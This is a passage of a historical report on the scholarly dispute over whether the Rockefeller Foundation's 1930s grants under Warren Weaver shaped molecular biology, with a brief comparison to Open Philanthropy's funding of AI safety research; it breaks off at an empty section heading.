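# Did Foundations Steer the Science They Paid For? The Historians' Dispute and Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Safety

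## What did the Rockefeller Foundation do, and what are the historians arguing about?

The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller established the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, in 1913. During the 1930s it paid for a programme of biology research that one of its officers (employees who find, judge and recommend grants) came to call "molecular biology". Historians of science have disagreed since the early 1980s about what that money did. Some describe a partnership between officers and scientists, while others stress the power of the patron, the person or body that pays for research but does not carry it out. A similar question arises today about Open Philanthropy, which has become one of the main funders of AI safety research, work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm.

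### Foundations before government money

Before the Second World War, American government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did. But as Robert Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* (1976), government and industry designed and carried out that research themselves, so they affected universities mostly as employers of graduates. University scientists depended mainly on the large private foundations, above all Carnegie and Rockefeller. According to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, medical research in universities and hospitals also depended mainly on a few foundations, while the federal government was strong in agriculture, technical standards and geology.

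A foundation like Rockefeller's spends the income from an endowment. Its officers propose grants and its trustees approve them. Rockefeller's trustees were conservative men from business and public life. The foundation answers to no electorate, and its right to influence national institutions was publicly controversial before the First World War. The trustees therefore feared any grant that critics might describe as "dictating the course of scientific research".

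Their solution in the 1920s was to give to institutions and let the institutions decide. Two of the several Rockefeller boards then operating put large sums into the natural sciences. The International Education Board gave $16 million and the General Education Board gave $12.2 million. Less than 2 per cent of either sum went directly to research. The rest paid mostly for buildings and endowments, and committees of the National Research Council, a body of scientists, chose who received fellowships. The boards still chose which institutions to fund, and Kohler reports that 98 per cent of the General Education Board's science money went to nine of them.

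By the middle of the decade this way of giving had lost much of its effect, partly because it had worked. Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) describes universities that had outgrown their benefactors, with eight private ones holding endowments of $20 million to $69 million each. Raymond Fosdick, the Rockefellers' chief counsel and a trustee, wrote in 1927 that the boards' funds were no longer large enough to have much effect on higher education by their size alone. To have influence, the boards had to concentrate their money. They were also competing with one another for territory, and in 1928 Fosdick merged them into a single foundation with five divisions, including one for the natural sciences.

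The merged Foundation put research ahead of teaching and practical application, and it supported individuals where its predecessors had supported institutions. It also adopted grants for specific, agreed pieces of research, later called project grants, which became its preferred way of funding science. This last change matters most for the dispute, because an officer who must approve a particular experiment has to judge which experiments are worth doing. A patron that pays for a building has little say over the experiments inside it.

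### Warren Weaver's programme

The Foundation did little to carry out the new policy in its first few years. The natural sciences division spent $11.9 million between 1929 and 1932, two-thirds of it still on capital, and only $368,000 on research grants to individuals. The division's purpose was also unsettled. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, ran it in 1928 and 1929 before becoming president of the Foundation. In September 1930 he persuaded Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, to take over the division, and Spoehr proposed work on the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Spoehr resigned the following August. That autumn Mason chose Warren Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin, who became director in 1932.

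Weaver was a mathematician. He had begun as a mathematics teacher and accepted the Rockefeller post before he was thirty-eight, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir (2024). He had no training in biology, but he arrived convinced that the long-range future of physical science lay in its application to living things, which was also what Mason and the trustees hoped to hear. Kohler treats the choice of field as a historical accident. The sequence of directors supports him, because the division might well have spent the decade on forests and photosynthesis if Spoehr had stayed.

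Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered much more than biology. It had major sections on the earth and atmosphere, genetics, and quantitative psychology, and smaller ones on subjects such as the structure of matter and the theory of probability. The Depression had cut the Foundation's income, and Mason struck out most of the list. He left the "mathematics, physics, and chemistry of vital processes", which included genetics, and a small earth science program, which the trustees ended in 1934.

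For the next few years Weaver worked closely with Alan Gregg, the head of the medical sciences division, and the two men presented their grants to the trustees as parts of one large "science of man". After a review of the Foundation's policy in 1934 the trustees urged Weaver to rename his programme "experimental biology". In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, gave Gregg the work on hormones, nutrition and sex, which left Weaver free to move closer to chemistry. (The Rockefeller Archive Center gives the programme's first name as "vital essences", but Kohler, working from the Foundation's own memoranda, has "vital processes".)

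Under each name, the idea was to bring instruments and methods from physics and chemistry into biology. The historians in this dispute call this technology transfer. Weaver's grants supported isotopes, which let a chemist follow a substance through the body, and ultracentrifuges, which spin solutions fast enough to separate large molecules. They also supported X-ray crystallography, a way of working out how a crystal's atoms are arranged from the pattern of X-rays it scatters.

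In the Foundation's annual report for 1938, Weaver announced a new branch of science, "molecular biology", which was "beginning to uncover many secrets concerning the ultimate units of the living cell". Robert Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, credits him with first using the term for a broad research programme. But James Watson and Francis Crick did not work out the structure of DNA until 1953, and Vivette García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, places the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. Weaver had moved on by then. Federal money had overtaken the Foundation's after the war, and in 1951, as CSPO recounts, he presented a plan to shift the Foundation's funds elsewhere and turned his own attention to agriculture in Latin America.

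### Three questions inside one

Asking whether the Foundation steered biology raises several questions: whether it had an agenda, whether its money changed what scientists did, and whether it produced the new field. A historian can consistently answer yes to one and no to another, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as if it settled the others.

Nobody seriously doubts that the Foundation had an agenda. In 1934 Weaver told the trustees that it had "a unique chance to correlate and direct existing forces" in science. It is less clear that the Foundation invented this agenda. Kohler finds nothing new in it, because the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his school were already saying that the next great advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene, and chemists had been promoting biology as a field for research throughout the 1920s. If Weaver took his plan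 from scientists, an officer who pressed it on other scientists was partly passing on their colleagues' views.

Popular accounts tend to skip to the third question and give the Foundation most of the credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits it with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science", and a forum post, *A report on scientific branch creation*, says Weaver more or less created the field by funding it early. The timing is evidence, but it can support two interpretations. The Rockefeller Archive Center argues that quick progress in the 1930s and 1940s drew in government and industry, in which case the early money mattered out of proportion to its size. García Deister, following Pnina Abir-Am, replies that steady funding between 1930 and 1960 does not show that the Foundation was important to the discipline that took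 shape afterwards, when governments had brought in their own money and purposes.

The second question, about what scientists did, needs more precise terms because money can affect the content of a science in several ways. Here, "steering" means any such effect.

Selection occurs when a patron funds some existing lines of work and not others. This changes the mix of research it supports, even if no scientist changes topic. For example, the end of the Rockefeller Foundation's earth science grants in 1934 shifted the balance of the science it funded without requiring any geologist to become a biologist.

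Redirection occurs when a particular scientist takes up work that he or she would not have done without the patron. Weaver claimed this effect in 1936, when he reported "reorientations of interest which would not have occurred" without his programme. His claim calls for caution because he was judging his own success, but in the same report he admitted that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research without changing its nature.

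Framing, in which the patron influences which questions and explanations count as important, is harder to observe. Fosdick conceded in 1934 that a foundation's funds gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". The historian Edward Yoxen argued, in García Deister's summary, that one purpose of organising grants around chosen problems was to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. Once a problem was described in molecular terms, solving it meant experimenting and measuring at the molecular level.

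Small differences in wording can change which of these effects an account describes. The Rockefeller Archive Center writes that Weaver and his staff identified researchers whose work crossed disciplines and "persuaded them to tackle biological research". Hans-Jörg Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, writes that Weaver funded physicists, chemists and mathematicians "who were willing to engage with biological questions". "Persuaded" suggests that Weaver redirected researchers, while "willing" is compatible with his having only selected them. Both sentences could describe the same grant to the same physicist, and the grant record alone would not settle which description was better.

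### The historians

The first of these historians was Kohler, whose 1976 article, based on the Foundation's archive, presents Weaver as a "manager of science" who chose projects to fit a plan and looked for people to carry them out. Two years later Kohler added that Weaver selected areas of research without intruding on the research itself. His book *Partners in Science* (1991) widened the scope to American foundations and natural scientists from 1900 to 1945. Kohler portrays Weaver as much more active than the word "partners" might suggest. He is mostly interested in the first two questions, and in the working relationship through which an agenda reached the laboratory.

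Abir-Am's 1982 article, *The Discourse on Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s*, attacked the standard view at the time, that the Foundation's policies had played a central part in the rise of molecular biology. According to García Deister, Abir-Am argued that the Foundation paid to bring physicists' techniques into biology, which Abir-Am called "colonisation", and sped up the life sciences' shift towards molecules, but had no direct role in making molecular biology a discipline. Her answer is therefore a critical yes to the second question and no to the third. Yoxen, Olby and two other historians, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst, each published a reply.

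Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* followed in 1993. According to the publisher's description, molecular biology resulted from systematic efforts by leading scientists and their supporting foundations to direct research towards a vision of science and society that they already held. Her main case was the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), one of Weaver's largest beneficiaries. One reviewer read the book as alleging a conspiracy, but Kay was not accusing the Foundation of buying the scientists. The reviewer later restated her answer, with some sarcasm, on the letters page of Caltech's *Letters*, writing that the Foundation "did not have to co-opt the Caltech biologists" because they already shared its outlook. Of the three, Kay comes closest to answering yes to the third question, but she describes scientists and patrons acting together, and the effect that concerns her most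 is framing.

Of the three historians, Abir-Am is the most critical of the Foundation's influence on biology and also gives it the least credit for the new discipline. Their views therefore don't fit on a single scale from harmless patron to powerful one.

### Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Open Philanthropy's money through their own foundation, Good Ventures. The organisation makes grants in fields including global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this report uses the old name for earlier events. Its position in AI safety resembles Weaver's in biology in some respects. Its officers hold views about which problems matter and judge proposals from outside researchers, and they began doing so when the field was small and had few other funders. AI companies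 also pay for a great deal of safety research, but their own employees do much of it, so the companies resemble the industrial laboratories of the 1930s more than the foundations. Open Philanthropy's agenda is as easy to find as Rockefeller's was, but it is harder to establish whether its grants changed what researchers worked on or went to people who would have done the same work anyway.

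## Why did Robert Kohler describe officers and scientists as partners?

Kohler called officers and scientists "partners" in his 1991 book, but the relationship he described grew out of a change in how the Foundation gave money, which he had already traced in 1976. In the 1920s, an officer could give away millions without knowing what any particular chemist was working on. By 1934, he had to know this in some detail, and he needed the chemist's cooperation to prepare a proposal for the trustees.

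### From buildings to projects

The General Education Board had earmarked only about $134,000 of its science money for research. Rockefeller's medical education programmes put $28.1 million into medical schools between 1914 and 1932, but before 1929 they spent only $60,000 on research as such. Research spending was deliberately low because Wickliffe Rose, who ran both education boards, and his colleague Abraham Flexner thought a grant to one investigator for one project was no better than academic charity. They preferred to "make the peaks higher", which meant giving to the strongest universities and expecting competition to reform or eliminate the rest.

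Rose and Flexner bitterly opposed the merged Foundation's turn towards research, and both retired in 1928. In Kohler's account, the officers who remained began making science policy. They needed staff who could judge research proposals and keep in touch with many projects, but they had little experience to draw on. At a two-day conference in October 1930, they debated whether to support institutions or individuals, and training or research. They agreed only to keep paying for National Research Council fellowships.

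Weaver had hoped to rely mostly on grants to institutions, which university committees would share out. He also planned to offer other support, including fellowships awarded by expert committees and grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows in their first jobs. The project grant was a provisional compromise between the institutional grant and the small personal one. But the yield on the Foundation's securities fell from 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 to 4.21 per cent four years later. In the crisis that followed, the Foundation suspended both the institutional grants and the scattered small ones. Weaver had to fall back on project grants, which happened to give him the most control.

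### How an officer made a grant

Weaver's programme reached into eight disciplines, so he first had to find contacts in all of them. In the early years he relied on the National Research Council's committees and fellowship boards. As he grew more confident, he looked for applicants and chose projects himself. He considered setting up six more Council committees, on subjects such as nutrition and genetics, but only to survey their fields and point out promising people. The Rockefeller Foundation would still make the decisions. The Foundation says he also had three full-time officers to help him, and it now describes his approach as building relationships and sharing information.

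In 1946 Weaver described how he went about it in a booklet for new officers in his division. The historian Michael Barany (2018) examines the booklet in *A postwar guide to winning a science grant*. It is unusually frank, though it is better evidence of settled habits than of what Weaver did in 1933. Weaver told officers to travel widely, meet scientists whenever they could and record the conversations in official diaries. For laboratory visits, he recommended "sitting on stools and smoking with them" over a formal interview. He also wanted officers to see scientists at home. He thought choosing a person from letters of recommendation or experts' evaluations was like "buying out of a catalogue".

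An officer also had to decide which fields to fund, and scientific merit was only part of that decision. Weaver looked for a field that had already had some success and where a moderate sum would still produce visible results. He kept support for experimental embryology small because he thought the important chemical advances were some way off. He supported nutrition only where it touched the biochemistry of vitamins, since government agencies and drug companies were already paying for the rest. Biophysics had no university departments and few secure jobs, so the Foundation would have had to endow chairs and laboratories to build it up, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics had established methods, a supply of recruits, and problems that the new instruments could open up. This selection meant that a good embryologist could miss out because of Weaver's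 view of when the money would produce results.

Most of the projects applied a physical technique to a biological problem, and most required physical scientists and biologists to work together. Kohler writes that Weaver helped formulate particular schemes of research, and that because each grant was for a specific project, Weaver could select projects carefully and often "discreetly" influence them. Kohler gives no example there of a proposal that Weaver changed, so the passage is better evidence that Weaver could influence projects than that he did.

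A grant usually paid about $6,700 a year for three years, or about $20,000 in all, and the university paid the overheads. The sum was large enough that trustees did not complain that the Foundation was scattering its money, and small enough not to look extravagant. Grants shared across departments also suited trustees who distrusted the boundaries between academic disciplines.

Three early grants show the pattern. Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen, worked with biologists and biochemists at Columbia University on biological uses of heavy water. In Copenhagen, the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh received money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. The Swedish chemist The Svedberg received a grant to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemical work.

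By the end of 1933 the division had made five such grants. A year later Weaver had selected 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics. Thirty-one were in the United States, and six of the eight in Europe were in biochemistry. At the usual rate, all 39 would have cost about $260,000 a year. That was less than a tenth of the division's average annual spending between 1929 and 1932, when most of the money went on capital, but the officers had much more say over the smaller sum.

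### The 1934 appraisal

The trustees approved the new programme in December 1933, apparently without much argument, but they were worried about the Foundation's future and at the same meeting appointed a committee to appraise its work. Income was down, and the bills for winding up the programmes of the 1920s were about to peak. One trustee, Ernest Hopkins, thought the Foundation had invested too heavily in remote futures that civilisation might never reach, and wanted to spend a large share of the money on studying crime. Fosdick chaired the committee and wrote the report himself, as the other two members took little part.

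He also asked a group of scientists for their opinion of Weaver's programme. Mason nominated only academic biologists. Fosdick chose Simon Flexner as chairman. Flexner was Abraham's brother and directed the Rockefeller Institute, where department heads pursued whatever problems they thought important. Kohler suspects Fosdick picked Flexner because he knew Flexner disliked the Foundation's programmes.

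Flexner was the most vigorous critic. He argued that such a plan would inevitably shut out some areas of research and tempt scientists into others for the grants rather than out of interest. He thought the officers might have imposed their ideas on individual laboratories, and he doubted that either side could stay neutral when the Foundation was so powerful. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology and medicine. He also denied that the programme was new, because physical and chemical methods were general tools that any biologist might use. He told Fosdick that, as a trustee, he would have approved parts of the programme but not the whole. He believed he could have pointed to projects that were framed more to fit the Foundation's scheme than to be feasible.

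Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, objected to planning in principle. He asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism" and opposed any interference with individual genius. William Howell, an emeritus professor of physiology at Johns Hopkins University, also worried about scientists' independence, but he wanted the Foundation to stop following scientific fashion. He proposed that it set long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them.

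In this report's terms, Flexner predicted both selection and redirection. His letters are good evidence that an informed scientist saw these dangers at the time, but weaker evidence that either had happened, because he said he could have given examples but named none in the letters Kohler quotes. He also had his own model of research to defend. The Institute he directed ran on Rockefeller money too, and its scientists had the freedom that he thought a planned programme would take from others.

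Fosdick privately said he got "very little" from the group's reports, beyond a general feeling that the programme was good if properly limited. He thought the Foundation had settled the question of planned research in 1928. Yet he granted the critics' central point about money, writing in the committee's report that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal for the prosecution of these studies". This admission is more specific than his remark about trends and styles of thought, because he expected institutions to change their work to get the money. His remedy was for the Foundation to use good judgement and remain vigilant. He did not propose giving outside scientists any power to check the officers.

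He had doubts about Weaver, though. In March 1934 he had invited Weaver home and warned him against overselling the programme to the trustees and supporting "bizarre" or "esoteric" projects. After Flexner's group failed to reach a clear conclusion, Fosdick turned to David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School. Edsall had backed Weaver's programme throughout, but he expected a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" over decades and saw no dependable evidence that large spending would bring quick results. He favoured paying for promising schemes, including risky ones, and advised against rushing into a comprehensive plan.

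Fosdick followed Edsall's advice. The trustees barred larger budgets and large projects, trimmed fellowships outside the special programmes and stopped grants to scientifically weak institutions. They also abolished the "fluid" research grants that universities could spend as they liked. The officers were to use grants for individual research within their own programmes as much as possible. These measures saved money, but they also gave the officers more control, because others had decided how to spend most of the money that was cut. Weaver took the appraisal as permission to concentrate funding further, and Kohler thinks he read it correctly.

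The episode does not fit easily with the idea of a partnership. The Foundation asked eminent scientists whether its officers should plan research, received serious objections and gave the officers a larger role. But Flexner, Dakin and Howell were senior men judging the programme from outside, and the scientists applying to Weaver might well have answered differently. Another group of experts reviewed the programme in 1938. They disliked the name "experimental biology" but enthusiastically approved of Weaver's policies and procedures, though Kohler notes that Weaver had by then learned how to guide such a committee.

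### What Weaver thought he had changed

Weaver gave his own assessment in a progress report of May 1936, about three years into the programme. He admitted that much of the money had bought more research of the same kind, and said that the programme's main success lay in its deeper influences, "as yet potentially rather than actually".

As his best evidence, he listed the work of nine scientists, including the Copenhagen group, the Caltech chemist Linus Pauling, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, the organic chemist Robert Robinson and William Astbury, who studied large biological molecules with X-rays. The list is short for a programme that had selected 39 projects by the end of 1934, and it is a patron's list. Pauling had already received a Foundation grant around 1930, when the division under Mason was supporting X-ray crystallography in chemistry. His later success could mean that Weaver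 changed the direction of Pauling's research, or that Weaver kept backing a scientist the Foundation already knew was good.

Kohler goes further than Weaver did. He argues that the policy changed the direction of some disciplines, above all biochemistry, and his evidence is who received the grants. Only a few recipients in biochemistry and biophysics, among them Hans Clarke and Hans Krebs, were biochemists in the conventional sense. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously missing. Most of the money went to chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists, because Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists had emerged, many of them from the Foundation's programme, who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

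If Kohler is right about this, a foundation can change a discipline's direction just by selecting whom to fund. The established biochemists could carry on as before while the new money went to people with different training. Weaver may also have redirected some of those people, since a physicist who takes up proteins has changed subject. But we can't tell from a list of recipients and their disciplines whether they were already moving towards biology when he found them.

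### What the word "partners" claims

In 1976 Kohler called Weaver a "manager of science", meaning an executive who sets priorities for a large area and looks for weak points, without supervising anyone's daily work. He compared Weaver with Walter Fletcher, the secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council. He also called Weaver a kind of "scientist-entrepreneur", borrowing the historian Charles Rosenberg's term for scientists who had built up agricultural research stations by bringing researchers together with the people who wanted their results. Weaver built a working relationship between university scientists and foundations.

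In *Partners in Science*, Kohler (1991) treated the scientists as entrepreneurs too. According to the publisher's summary, "entrepreneurial academic scientists" became intimate partners of the officers, and learning to win grants changed how they made their careers and did their work. Kohler had trained as a biochemist and began working in the Rockefeller archives when they opened in 1974. Ed Morman (1991), in a review for *College & Research Libraries*, reports that this work led Kohler to see securing resources, negotiating with patrons and competing for talent as parts of science "no less essential than bench research". On that view, a chemist who discusses a project with Weaver before applying is doing an ordinary part of a scientist's job, whereas Flexner would have seen the conversation as a threat to the chemist's independence.

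The case for mutual dependence is fairly strong. The scientists needed money, and few other patrons were offering it. Weaver needed scientists who were able and willing to produce results that would satisfy his trustees, and he could not always find them. He complained in 1936 that weakness in American chemistry was limiting his whole programme, and that the country had fewer than five leading organic chemists. He had similar trouble in biophysics, because talented young physicists would not enter a field with so few permanent jobs.

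The partnership also rested more on a shared style of work than on problems that the Foundation had set. In the 1920s another officer, Edwin Embree, had begun a programme in "human biology" that concentrated on topics such as heredity and race. Fosdick rejected that model in 1928 because he did not want a programme organised around a specific problem. Weaver's programme instead favoured a kind of method, and scientists who accepted it could pursue many different questions, from cell structure to the effects of mutation. This is in some tension with Kohler's 1976 account, in which Weaver formulated particular schemes and then looked for people to carry them out. Both descriptions may be accurate for different grants.

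Kohler also changed his mind about whether Weaver's methods had anticipated those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal patrons of research after the war. In 1976 he suggested that they had, but by 1991, as Morman reports, he thought the agencies differed too much from Weaver's program in scale and in the relationship between patron and scientist. He saw the grants of the National Cancer Institute, founded in 1937, as a closer precedent. His later view fits the idea of a partnership, because it implies that large public agencies did not reproduce Weaver's personal dealings with his scientists.

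### Unequal partners

Officers and scientists depended on each other, but officers had more power. Weaver could find another chemist more easily than a chemist could find another foundation. Morman notes that Weaver's division had no peer review, so an applicant could not count on other scientists to overrule an unsympathetic officer. The trustees made the final decision, but Barany found that an officer's personal assessment could determine whether a grant was approved.

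Weaver knew this and advised his officers to hide it. In the 1946 booklet he warned them against enjoying the power of a "Scientific Santa Claus". He suggested that they tell applicants a "committee" would consider the proposal, although no such committee existed. He told them never to explain a refusal, because "explained declinations always bounce back", and not to promise a professor that his grant would follow him to another university. Some of this was ordinary caution, but the invented committee suggests that officers and applicants were not equal partners.

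The booklet also shows who had trouble becoming a partner. Weaver assumed that a woman's scientific career would last about half as long as a man's because she would probably marry and leave, and he required "a considerably stronger than average case" before giving her a fellowship. He wrote that race, religion and politics were irrelevant in themselves, but that an officer should care if they might limit a candidate's effectiveness as a future leader. Barany points out that, in practice, this made discrimination elsewhere a reason for the Foundation to turn someone down. These rules influenced who did science, and a study of scientists who worked successfully with the Foundation could easily miss their effect.

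Barany's evidence also supports part of Kohler's case. He argues that the Foundation's attention to character and connections let it be relatively hands-off about the work itself. If so, the officers had the most power before the award, and "partners" better describes their relationship with scientists once the research was under way. A scientist who agreed to alter a proposal in those early conversations may have been persuaded that the change was a good idea, or may have thought he would lose the grant if he refused. Kohler's phrase about discreet influence covers both cases, but anyone asking whether the Foundation redirected research needs to distinguish between them.

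The physicist John Ziman praised the book in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* as a source of detailed information, with "many valuable lessons for the coming years". Morman thought it told an important story well, but he found little in it about working scientists beyond their dealings with the foundations, and nothing about the development of scientific knowledge. These gaps limit what the book can prove about whether foundations steered science. Morman also thought that Kohler clearly admired Weaver. Kohler's 1976 article supports this view, since he ends it by regretting that public funding of science so often lacks "a keen and discriminating vision".

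Kohler's account is admiring, but it describes an active patron. *Where Do, and Should, Science and Science Education Happen?* (2025) cites him alongside two of the Foundation's critics, Abir-Am and Kay, to support the claim that officers such as Weaver used their funds to "actively construct the methods and content" of the life sciences. Kohler differs from the critics in how he interprets that activity. Morman found little discussion of the politics of philanthropy in *Partners in Science*, and an implicit assumption that the Rockefellers and their associates wanted only to advance knowledge disinterestedly. Abir-Am had put the patron's power at the centre of her account nine years earlier.

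## What did Pnina Abir-Am say the Foundation's money did to biology?

In a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Abir-Am argued that the Foundation's money brought physicists' authority into biology along with their instruments, and that it did not lead directly to the discipline of molecular biology. These claims need different evidence, and her critics did not all attack the same one.

### Physicists in biology

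Weaver justified technology transfer by pointing to a gap between the sciences. In a 1950 paper on his programme, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he asked why we seem to know "so much more about atoms than we do about men". If the answer was that physicists had better tools, a foundation could help by bringing those tools to biology. Olby describes Weaver's idea of molecular biology as dominated by instruments, with delicate new techniques used to study ever smaller parts of the cell.

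Abir-Am wrote that technology transfer commonly involves moving techniques together with the knowledge that goes with them. In García Deister's account of the argument, the Foundation hoped for rapid progress and picked its scientists carefully, favouring those who were also good administrators. In Olby's summary, Abir-Am saw this as a form of imperialism, in which physicists from a high-status field thought of themselves as conquering a low-status one, and their power came from instruments they were qualified to operate.

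"Colonisation" is a stronger claim than technology transfer. A biologist who borrows a chemist's method to answer her own question gains a tool without giving anything up. Biology is colonised only if physicists' judgement starts to outrank biologists' on which questions are worth asking or what counts as good evidence. That would be framing, and it could happen even if no biologist changed topic.

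It is hard to tell from the record of a single project whether this happened. In October 1934 the physicist Leonard Ornstein, of Utrecht, and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, of Delft, applied jointly to the Foundation for money for biophysical research. The following July a Foundation officer, W. E. Tisdale, wrote to Weaver that the biologists had at first been "very much lost" in Ornstein's laboratory, while the physicists had been confused by the biology. By then relations were excellent, and Kluyver said that Ornstein's constant checks on his light sources had taught him about accuracy.

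In this project Kluyver, the biologist, looks more like a colleague of Ornstein, the physicist, than a subordinate. He was joint director, and the group's early papers generally named both men as its heads. The Foundation also kept funding the group until 1957, sixteen years after Ornstein died. The biologists did work in Ornstein's laboratory and learn his standards, which could be taken as evidence of colonisation. Kluyver described learning those standards as a gain, though he had good reason to sound content when he was talking to the officer who handled his grant.

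### Who made the discipline?

Abir-Am's second claim is that molecular biology became a discipline in the 1960s through a particular combination of power and knowledge from both physics and biology, and that the Foundation's contribution was more apparent than real. García Deister supports her by citing the historian Susan Wright, who found that government grants with specific objectives marginalized the private foundations just after the Second World War.

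According to Olby, she also attributed the new field's success to biological thinking rather than instruments. If she was right, and the Foundation mostly supplied physical techniques, then it paid for the less important contribution.

The history of the science gives her some support. Olby distinguishes the broad molecular biology of the 1930s and 1940s, which Weaver had in mind, from a narrower field that formed in the 1950s around DNA and how it directs the making of proteins. Researchers in the earlier period generally assumed that genes were made of protein. Researchers in the later field began by rejecting this assumption, so their field did not simply grow out of the research of the 1930s.

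But Olby also finds some continuity between the two generations. Scientists were already discussing in the 1930s how a molecule might be copied from a template, and both generations looked for straightforward chemical and physical explanations of life. CSPO also names the Foundation as the main initial funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick were working when they discovered the structure of DNA. This weakens Abir-Am's case but does not refute her claim, because she denied only a direct role, and helping to fund the laboratory was an indirect one. Watson had come there from the Phage Group, a circle of researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria, and genetics had shaped that group's approach more than Weaver's instruments had.

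Much also depends on what one means by a discipline. Writing in 1990, Olby observed that molecular biology had no societies or international congresses of its own. Its main journal, founded in 1959, was the idea of a commercial publisher, Kurt Jacoby, who had to persuade the scientists that it was worth supporting. Molecular biologists did have influence as government advisers, which they could use to draw money towards their kind of research. Weaver has a fair claim to have promoted molecular biology early if the term means a way of explaining living things. But if it means a network with influence over public funding, the Foundation's grants of the 1930s had little to do with its origin.

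### Power without credit

Admirers of the Foundation and critics of its power often agree about how much it achieved. Philanthropy Roundtable, an organisation for donors, quotes Duke University researchers who call Weaver's programme a well-known example of a foundation "redirecting the course of intellectual discovery in a constructive way". A hostile historian could agree that the programme redirected discovery but deny that it did so constructively.

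Abir-Am did not accept it. A historian can consistently criticise a patron's power and doubt its achievements, because a patron can decide who gets an ultracentrifuge without being able to decide who will have the idea that matters twenty years later.

Her work can therefore be cited in support of quite different accounts. Rheinberger says the foundations played a "vital role" in setting the stage for molecular biology, and in the same passage cites one of her later works, along with Kohler's book, for Weaver's commitment to research that crossed disciplines. She could agree that the Foundation had prepared the way for molecular biology, but she objected to historians who also credited it with the science itself.

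### Four replies

The four replies and Abir-Am's answer appeared together in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. García Deister's reference list dates all five pieces to 1982, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The list places them in volume 14 of the journal and Abir-Am's original article in volume 12, and Abir-Am dated them to 1984 in a 1985 article.

Fuerst's reply concerned the definitions of molecular biology and of policy. According to García Deister, Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques for problems biologists already had and had also defined which problems would count as molecular biology. On this view, physics influenced biology even more deeply than in Abir-Am's account of instruments, but it did so through ideas.

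Fuerst had already argued that reductionism, the view that biology can ultimately be explained by physics and chemistry, was central to the field. According to Olby, Fuerst defended this against the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, who thought reductionism had been peripheral. For Fuerst it was enough that the early molecular biologists believed such an explanation would be possible in the long term, and he took their statements about the aims of their field as evidence of this belief. Crick, for instance, said that the ultimate aim was to explain "all biology in terms of physics and chemistry". Although such statements are good evidence of what molecular biologists hoped for, they are poor evidence of Weaver's reasons for approving or rejecting particular applications.

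Bartels asked in the title of her reply whether the Foundation's funding policy for molecular biology had been a success or a failure. Her other research, on how scientists came to understand protein synthesis, shows why that is hard to answer. Olby recounts that she found two rival programmes. Biochemists in one thought that a set of enzymes assembled each protein and selected its parts, while researchers in the other thought that the cell copied proteins from a template. The template theory won, but the modern account grew out of the argument between the two, and three of the scientists most closely associated with that account had started on the enzyme side. Judging a patron by whether it backed the winning theory would therefore overlook what the losing programme contributed.

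Olby's reply was about Weaver's support of Astbury and Pauling, two of the scientists whose work Weaver had singled out in 1936. His 1990 chapter sets out his disagreement more fully. He grants Abir-Am that reductionism has a sociological side, but thinks this does not make its intellectual side redundant. He is also unconvinced that what she described as the physicists' instrument-led conquest lacked biological thinking.

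Astbury is his best example. At Leeds, Astbury first used X-rays to study keratin, the protein of wool, horn and nail, and proposed a molecular structure that accounted for its elasticity and strength as well as its chemistry. His laboratory then took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, which include DNA. Astbury noticed that the units in these chains were spaced almost exactly like those in a protein chain, and he speculated that this fit might explain how viruses and genes are duplicated. He was wrong about the details, but he was applying a tool from physics to a biological question. He later wrote that molecular biology implied "not so much a technique as an approach".

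Olby also gives the training of eleven of the field's founders. Only three (Crick, Max Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins) had trained solely as physicists. Three more had trained in both physics and chemistry, and the others came from chemistry, medicine or biology. He adds that the only physicists with a major influence were those who immersed themselves in biology, and that biochemists supplied many of the essential techniques. This is strong evidence against any simple story of physicists taking over. But it does not count against Abir-Am's second claim, and may even support it, because she too thought the field owed much to biological reasoning.

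Yoxen doubted that technology transfer had been central to the Foundation's programme. In a 1982 chapter, which García Deister discusses, he traced molecular biology to changes in how the Foundation distributed power and money. He argued that the officers wanted to identify phenomena common to all organisms that scientists could study by experiment and measurement. They tried to select the problems, experimental systems and methods, and to coordinate the results. This produced a "scientific establishment", a system that put large resources behind specific projects organised around core problems. Competition then forced molecular biologists to specialise further in solving such problems, and they increasingly came to treat living matter as something to be used.

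Yoxen therefore saw more steering than Abir-Am did, with framing at the centre of it.

### Abir-Am's answer

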